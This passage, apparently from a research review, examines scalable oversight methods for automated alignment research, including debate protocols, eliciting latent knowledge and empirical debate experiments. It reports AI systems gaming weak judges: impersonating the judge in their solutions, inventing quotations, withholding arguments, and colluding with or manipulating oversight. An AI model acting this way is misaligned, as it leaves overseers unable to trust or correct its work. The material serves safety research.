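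People made the fuzzy judgements in both experiments before the agents started work. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) therefore counts benchmark design as conceptual research, even though the same people usually design and run the experiments. Wen and colleagues expect benchmark design to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

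If agents also start designing benchmarks, an undetected flaw in a benchmark could affect every later study that uses it. Some failures have no benchmark yet because they are rare or new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for several days, so each experiment would take far longer than the half-hour runs that let Chen's agents try so many ideas.

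### Could checkable research help with the rest?

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, thinks that progress on the checkable problems could help with the others. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by following its arguments, while most other people have to rely on the authors' reputation and on peer review. We usually combine the two kinds of evaluation. A manager who can spot accidental bugs but not carefully hidden ones can still trust an employee's code if there is good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

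We know much less about how AI agents produce their work, so we have to rely more on checking it. In the scenario that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the agents have no bad intentions and still get things wrong, so developers would need evidence of the agents' reliability as well as their good intentions.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some research, success means raising a single number, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. Normal science is less clear-cut, but people can check it with experiments and mathematics, and he thinks they have a good record of judging it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can check claims only by thinking and arguing, and their record is much weaker. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and considers it unusually easy to experiment on because researchers can run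 tests at computer speed and look inside the models.

Agents that do this empirical work well could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight itself. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Or it could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance enable people to find them. The methods that worked best could then help people judge conceptual research.

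Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and research finished after a model's training data ends. They disagree mainly about how far the results would extend. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and checking it on harder ones, as evidence about problems too hard for anyone to check. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can directly measure whether the results extend to those problems, so developers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it or a better way of judging the hard problems.

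Carlsmith accepts that a scheming model could manipulate this kind of evidence, and that failures in alignment research may do more harm than failures elsewhere. He also accepts that any safety case for an automated researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without major conceptual advances. In the example of the ten tests, they would have to notice the shared assumption and decide how likely it was to be false. If they chose 2% instead of 20%, their risk estimate would be 2% instead of 17%, and they could not use any of the ten tests to check which probability was right.

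## What would an oversight method have to supply?

A developer who has to guess how likely an assumption is to be false needs an oversight method that supplies better judgements. In the low-stakes argument, losses from uncorrected errors over T decisions can reach ρεT, where ρ is the most one decision can lose and ε is the error rate. If ρ is one dollar and the developer can afford to lose $2,000 over a million decisions, ε has to be 0.2% or lower. The developer also has to know that the error rate is this low, even though most of the questions have no answer key. And the errors mustn't be concentrated where they compound, because 2,000 errors in one line of research could do far more than $2,000 of damage.

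In its 2025 paper on technical AI safety, Google DeepMind aims for a different standard, *amplified oversight*, in which the overseer's signal is as good as it could be if they understood all the system's reasons for its output. The retailer's AI analyst, for example, left out customers who had closed their accounts. If it did so to make the discount look better, an overseer who knew this would reject the report. If it hadn't noticed the omission, its reasons wouldn't reveal the problem, and the overseer would probably approve the report.

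The standard therefore deals best with errors a system makes knowingly, including any it places where reviewers won't look. It doesn't guarantee a low error rate. This matters less in Christiano's accounting, because he measures regret against an aligned system of equal ability, which wouldn't have noticed the missing customers either. The lack of a guarantee is more serious in safety research, where an honest mistake can also lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

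### Following one path through an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the idea that a person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge one small disagreement about it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

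At each stage, the debaters split a claim into smaller ones and pursue one of them. If every claim splits into ten over four levels, the full argument ends in 10,000 small questions, and a single debate reaches only one of them. Buhl and colleagues use M to refer to a hypothetical computation that works through every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every endpoint. M is too large to run. But debaters who can foresee where each path leads will steer towards the weakest point in the argument, so the result of one path should usually match the result of M. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who is better, even though it follows only one of the many possible sequences of moves.

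Buhl and colleagues use the first three claims of their safety case to turn this into an error rate. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could raise its average reward much by changing its behaviour. A developer can check that rewards have levelled off, but they may have done so only because training is stuck. A debater might also avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues had no reliable way to rule this out.

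Next, Buhl and colleagues claim that debaters at this equilibrium give mostly correct answers. They can't check this against known answers, because debate is used for questions that don't have them. Instead they argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers stay mostly true even if they are changed slightly. Mathematicians can work on the first claim. The second depends on the judges and the subject, so Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, leaving out value judgements.

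The last of the three claims is that online training keeps the error rate low during use. Developers put every answer and action through a debate and retrain the system every k steps on the same reward as before. They also have a copy of the model, trained as a checker, debate each finished research paper n times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of surviving each debate, and the debates failed independently, three debates would let through 0.8% of false papers. But a false paper that exploits a blind spot in the judges would survive all three. Requiring more debates also rejects more true papers. A true paper that survives 95% of debates would get through ten of them only 60% of the time.

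Online training can at best keep the error rate at the level debate training reached, so most of the difficulty lies in the second claim. AI companies have little practical experience with debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using debate protocols in production. The closest example is probably a method for training models on mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

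### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which appeared in experiments where people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

A quick test can prove that a very large number has factors even when nobody knows how to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. Each time the range is split again, the honest debater has to guess again, and will almost always end up disputing a claim that is true.

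Debaters found a general way to build such arguments. They picked a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong, then repeated this many times. After ten rounds, a false answer would rest on about five false claims, and the debater wouldn't know which ones were false.

A judge can't distrust all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 steps, and the opponent replies that each step has a small chance of being wrong, so there is probably an error somewhere. If the judge checks ten steps at random, all ten will be correct, but that would also happen 99% of the time in an equally long dishonest argument with one false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, for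 random checks to find the flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a solution that makes the debaters write out the complete argument in advance. This prevents obfuscation but gives up most of the savings that made debate attractive.

### Betting on the weak point

*Prover-estimator debate* gives the second debater, the estimator, an easier job. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns a probability to each instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability looks wrong and bets on whether it is too high or too low. The bigger the estimator's error, the more a correct bet earns. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement settles the bet in the final round.

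Suppose a prover makes an argument from 100 claims, and neither debater knows which one is false. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

Unfortunately, the estimator could give the same answer if all 100 claims were true. It would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only one point off on each claim, and an honest prover would earn almost nothing either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*. If each of the smaller answers has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most sδ, where s is a fairly small number that we can call the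 argument's sensitivity. (They write ρ for it, but it has nothing to do with the stakes bound.)

Their example is a review of drug studies in which two-thirds of the studies find that the drug works, and the majority decides. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so s is 4. An estimator that claims an 80% chance that the majority is wrong must be off by at least 20 points on some study, and the prover can exploit that error. If a conclusion instead depends on 100 claims that all have to be true, s is 100, and an error of less than one point per claim is enough to support the same 80% estimate.

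The protocol rejects an honest prover who has only an unstable argument. This makes debate less useful but doesn't let more false answers through. The tradeoff is reasonable for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, but it rules out most long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

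An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition. In the revised proof, the limit on the estimator's computation still includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten.

### A simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic. The critic can show that the prover's argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, in which case the prover loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that claim.

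The critic can challenge the drug review without knowing anything about drugs. If the prover is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies must be false or unfavourable, so picking one at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. When an argument has d levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/s^d, and the developer can repeat the debate until the chance of missing it is acceptably small. The table applies this bound to three levels of argument with 99 claims in each split.

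| How the claims support the conclusion | Sensitivity (s) | Guaranteed chance that one debate catches a false answer | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides, and 66 of 99 are in favour | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 290 |
| The majority decides, and 50 of 99 are in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

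In the last case, checking all 970,299 endpoints would take less work. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better when it can ask for human judgements but has no information about how people reach them. Further progress would require something beyond answers to questions, or better ways of splitting up problems.

Their protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee covers an average over many questions. A system could satisfy that guarantee while giving false answers to the few questions that mattered to its goals. Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. If the human answers at the endpoints were always right, and the developer ran enough debates, there would be no question on which a system could get away with a false answer.

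### Will training find these strategies?

A proof that honest play is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs the estimator's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. This shows that a good strategy exists, but a developer would have to find it by ordinary training. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what systems can learn through debate, not only on which answers a debate can certify.

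Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long reading passages, and more capable models judged the final claims. The debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such training works, and they don't think larger models alone would fix it.

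Their experiment can't really settle that. The models were so weak that the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts, whereas in the original game it would have learned by playing against the prover. The result suggests that the first claim of the safety case needs its own evidence, but it is weak evidence about what a capable model would learn.

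### Where the argument tree can mislead

Even an efficient copy of M is only as good as M. Debate theory assumes that everyone already accepts the rule for combining small claims into a conclusion. For the ten safety tests in the earlier example, the rule might be that a model is safe if most of the tests find no scheming. If all ten find none, this argument has a sensitivity of only 2, so it is very stable. A debate could correctly confirm all ten results, and the conclusion could still be false because the model recognised every test. The mistake would be in the rule, which no debater has to defend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail on safety assessments because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

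Some true answers have no argument that a judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and from generalising over many examples. A system that has seen thousands of training runs might correctly predict that a proposed experiment will fail, but be unable to give any reason beyond its resemblance to earlier failures. Buhl and colleagues expect this to matter in AI research, which depends heavily on taste. If developers reward only what a system can defend in a debate, they may end up with experiments that are easy to justify rather than likely to work.

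More dangerously, a false conclusion can have a convincing argument. A debater might claim that a model is honest, and support this with two smaller claims, that honest models don't deceive their users and that this model passed every test of honesty. The first is true if "honest" means never trying to mislead anyone, and the second if it means not stating falsehoods in the tests. A judge who sees only one of these claims has no reason to notice that "honest" means something different in the other.

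Barnes and Christiano dealt with such shifts through *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate examined later, so it can't tailor its answer to that part. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, and Buhl and colleagues leave combining the two as an open problem.

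### When the judges are wrong

All of these protocols rely on human answers at the endpoints. In practice, developers would use an AI model that simulates human judges, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Both the people and the model may make systematic errors. People may be wrong about the question, and the model may be wrong about what people would answer, perhaps deliberately if it colludes with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

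UK AISI proposes letting the critic override the judges' answers to questions on which they may be unreliable. Suppose the judges are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. The critic may choose any set of up to 1% of the questions and replace the judges' answers with its own. If it chooses questions about whether a researcher was right to exclude certain data, the prover has to win without relying on the judges' opinions about exclusions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the prover wins only if its argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

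The critic must not be able to change which questions it rejects as the debate goes on. UK AISI would therefore save a copy of the critic at the start and ask the copy about each question separately, with no memory of the others. Checking a random sample would show whether the copy was rejecting more than 1% of questions.

This handles scattered human errors well, but the allowance can be far too generous. One per cent of everything people might ask could easily include every question that bears on one research project. The critic could then reject all of the prover's evidence, however good it was. But if we count only the questions that come up in debates on that project, trained debaters can again steer the judge towards questions people get wrong.

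The developer also needs a way to choose the 1% figure, and the discussion under the proposal produced two suggestions. The developer could give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time, and count how often they overrule the ordinary judges. This catches the errors that better judges can see. Or the developer could raise the allowance until the system stopped making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. This would make the system as cautious as it could be while still doing useful work, but the resulting number would not measure how often people are wrong.

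### Choosing among equally good answers

Perfect judges would still approve every sound analysis, including the one that happens to favour a particular supplier. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point that debaters can be honest and follow the rules while disclosing information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

Pfau and Irving's *unexploitable search* is meant to make a system's choices among equally good answers unpredictable. For example, suppose a system writes 100 reports and can use either of two sound methods for each, one slightly better for supplier A and the other for supplier B. A biased system can favour A every time. If the system chooses at random, it will typically favour one supplier in about ten more reports than the other, and nobody can decide in advance which supplier that will be.

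Rewarding randomness directly doesn't solve the problem, because a coding agent could vary the names of its variables while making the same harmful choice every time. In Pfau and Irving's game, an adversary secretly picks a property that an answer might have, such as favouring supplier A, before the system answers. The adversary wins if the answer has that property and the adversary can produce a similar answer that lacks it and scores just as well. If the system leans towards some property, an adversary can win by picking it. With unlimited computing power, the system's best strategy is to choose evenly among the high-scoring answers.

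If every harmful answer has an equally good harmless neighbour, at least half of the system's answers will then be harmless. This guarantee offers little protection against security holes, since an attacker may need only one. It is more useful against slanted choices in a low-stakes setting, where slants in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Whether the game still works for systems with limited computing power is an open question. An alternative is to penalise a system for departing from how a person would have continued the same work. This encourages ordinary choices more directly, but it requires people who can do the work well enough to be worth imitating.

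### Knowing what the model knows

Christiano thought that finding a good objective would probably require "knowing what the model knows". Barnes and Christiano explain why by considering a model that knows that its plan will have bad consequences and that people would object. They focus on this case because they are concerned with harm from misalignment, not incompetence. If the model's supervisors knew everything it knew, they would foresee the same consequences and could train it not to make such plans.

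This fits the regret argument closely. An aligned system as capable as the model would have the same knowledge and would use it on people's behalf. An overseer would therefore only need to know what the model knows to penalise the choices where the model does worse than the aligned system would.

Debate is one way to extract this knowledge, but it works only for what a model can put into an argument. The Alignment Research Center calls the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions about what the model knows. People answer some of these questions, and the reporter is trained on their answers.

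Two different kinds of reporter could do well at this. One translates the model's knowledge into plain language. The other predicts what a person would believe after looking at the evidence, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the retailer's analyst has an internal record of dropping the closed accounts, and somebody asks whether its report covers all customers. The translator would answer no, while the predictor would answer yes because the report looks complete.

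Suppose people label 1,000 such questions and get ten wrong because the reports misled them. The predictor can match all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 990, so training favours the predictor. If the developer pays for more careful labelling and corrects all ten mistakes, both reporters match every label, and the training data no longer favours either. They would still differ on questions that even careful labellers get wrong, which are the questions the developer needed the reporter for.

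## How well do oversight methods do in tests?

To test whether an oversight method catches errors that people would otherwise miss, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer but someone else can. In a common design called *sandwiching*, non-experts answer hard questions with an AI system's help, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts. The name refers to the system's position between the two groups, since its answers draw on more knowledge than the non-experts have but are less reliable than the experts' answers.

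People can answer more accurately with a model's help without their judgement improving. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the model, and each extra message was associated with lower odds of a right answer. This may be because harder questions take longer to discuss, but the pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

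Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, which gives a score of 65%. The model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer, the pair scores 79%. That is more than either scores alone, even though the person catches none of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

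Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people did no better than the AI alone. In the first, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a short AI-written argument for each side reached 73%. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to look into, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

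The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so it was probably right. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help with models from 2023, and they don't take the result as evidence against stronger methods such as debate. The result does set a minimum standard for any method, which is to do better than simply deferring to the model.

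### Debates about a text the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result for debate on a realistic task. In each debate, two people argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where the judge talks to a single expert who has to defend an assigned answer.

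The judges' mistakes were also encouraging for debate. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which better consultants should do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

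AI debaters did better in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves, again on stories hidden from the judge. But a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found weak or no effects when the judge could see all the material, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

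A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, but can understand the decisive line as well as anyone once a debater quotes it. A judge assessing a mathematical proof can already see every line, so pointing to a faulty one helps only if the judge can tell that it is wrong. The retailer's reviewer lacked both information and expertise. A critic could reveal the missing customers by pointing to the raw data, but recognising an unsuitable comparison group takes some knowledge of statistics. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gains from debate had not yet carried over to cases with little or no hidden information.

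Researchers keep hiding information from the judge because this creates a clear gap between judge and debater while the right answer is still known. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), for example, the judge can't see the image that the debaters are discussing. The choice of comparison also favours debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that debate beat consultancy in experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusted such a consultant completely would score 50%. Real models are usually right more often than that, so trusting them is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than judges who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

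### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, saw the whole problem and the whole solution, and then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

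| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

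Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than without it, and rejected correct ones about as often. A second advocate for the solution didn't have the same effect in the programming tests, so the gain didn't come merely from more computation. The size of the effect is less certain, because a simpler prompt for the judge cut the largest programming gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

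The method needed a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. A wide gap in ability between debater and judge didn't guarantee success. The gpt-oss judge was of little help and did little checking. When its verdict was correct, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion. These two requirements for success are a good hypothesis rather than an established rule, because the evidence comes from only five pairs of models.

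Earlier studies found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics made this mistake less often than they approved wrong solutions. However, these critics had no incentive to mislead anyone. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same project, objected that the method sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions under training pressure.

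Weaker judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements together instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A step-by-step agreement was apparently easier for the weakest judge to follow than an argument. But two similar models may agree on the same mistake.

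In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In every game, oversight became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. For the same gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate. However, they assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

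### More judges, same mistakes

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, and its results are more encouraging about people than about AI judges. The experiment collected 507 decisions from people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

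This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs when the judge lacks expertise, rather than just access to a document. But people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate, compared with 50% for guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their test found no significant change.

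Groups of people did better, with their accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even as panels grew from three members to seven. When panel members were alike and discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

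We should expect something like this if AI judges share errors, because discussion can persuade the one judge that got the answer right to join the others. It is worse if a judge shares errors with the system it is judging, because it will then approve that system's mistakes. Most of the experiments here run that risk. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge and the debaters came from the same company. The study doesn't compare such a judge with an equally accurate one from another company, so we can't tell how many errors got through because the judge and debaters were related.

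Debate also had inconsistent effects on single AI judges. When researchers didn't give the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. A developer who tested debate with one judge could therefore get the opposite result after switching to another.

### Training on the verdicts

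Apart from the 2024 self-play study, all the results so far come from measuring a signal without training on it. But the low-stakes argument depends on what happens when a system trains on the signal for a long time and learns whatever the judge rewards.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide the best evidence on this question. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In one version, it read the model's solution and decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a critique written by the same model. The less the judge believed the solution, the more reward the model earned for the critique.

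Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language, and added comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

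With a critic, accuracy peaked later and then held steady. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and online training never stops, so a method that requires stopping at the right moment is of little use for online training.

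Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The model then exploited the judge faster, but adding a round in which the model answered the critique nearly restored the accuracy of the standard debate. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals made no difference to verdicts, perhaps because their critics hadn't been trained to win.

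Training also changed the false alarms. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training learn to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

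Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw the same tendency without a fix. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. With the weak judge, they ended up more accurate than those from training without a critic.

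This seemingly paradoxical result fits Rad and colleagues' rule that training works as long as a judge accepts good solutions more often than bad ones. A judge who accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most good work but still pushes training in the right direction. However, the result comes from a single training run for each setup, and the critic might have erased the remaining difference if training had continued.

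Other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, the model exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. This is worrying because comparing two outputs is the usual format for collecting human preferences. Asking for numbered steps also made things worse. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions quite well, so convincing the judge was harder than knowing the answer.

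### From accuracy to an error rate

Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time, so a direct reading gives an error rate ε of 0.16. At one dollar per decision, the regret bound allows uncorrected errors to lose $160,000 over a million decisions, 80 times the $2,000 that the developer in the earlier example could afford.

But 16% is the rate at which judges made mistakes about arguments that people wrote for an experiment. The bound depends on ε, the share of a system's decisions that are still wrong after it has trained on those judges, and 84% judge accuracy is compatible with almost any value of ε. If the judges' mistakes were random, ε could be close to zero, while if they always made mistakes on the same kinds of question, it would stay near 0.16. It could be far higher if the system finds a style of argument that works on every question. The impersonation in Kenton and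 colleagues' experiment was a trick of this kind, since it required no knowledge of the particular problem.

Average accuracy also hides the cases that matter most to training. A judge might grade 99 out of 100 attempts at a problem correctly but give its highest score to the one it misgrades. Its accuracy is 99%, but anyone who picks the attempt with the highest score will get a wrong answer.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and favoured the ones a weaker judge scored highest. Stronger selection raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed that drop in accuracy,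 but having the critic select its most effective critique brought no measurable further improvement. A rebuttal round improved results in programming and worsened them on formal proofs. The main results come from only 28 hand-picked problems, and selection can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one problem and applies to others.

Kenton and colleagues' results give a better estimate because they measured accuracy after training. The model trained on the right answers, which scored 77.3%, is a reasonable stand-in for the aligned system in the bound. Compared with that model, debate left the system wrong on at least an additional 2.6% of problems, and training without a critic left it wrong on at least an additional 4.7%. An ε of 0.026 is 13 times the 0.2% that the developer could tolerate. This estimate is rough, because they trained only one model on the right answers and used an answer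 key to find each peak in accuracy. Without a critic, the shortfall kept growing after the peak, so no single ε describes that system.

A developer would need about 1,500 independent questions to be 95% confident that a system's error rate was as low as 0.2%, even if the system made no errors. The logic set that Elasky and colleagues used has 120 problems, so a perfect score on it would show only that the rate was below about 2.5%. The larger test would also need a more accurate answer key than most. *When does debate help a weak judge* abandoned three datasets because too many of the answers marked correct were wrong.

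### What nobody has measured yet

None of these experiments, which run up to October 2026, tests oversight of a long research task without a known answer. The training experiments used mathematics problems with a single final answer. Carro and colleagues' debates were at most about 600 words long, far too short to examine the work behind a research paper. Kenton and colleagues call moving to areas without checkable answers the most critical open question. They warn that in those areas a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

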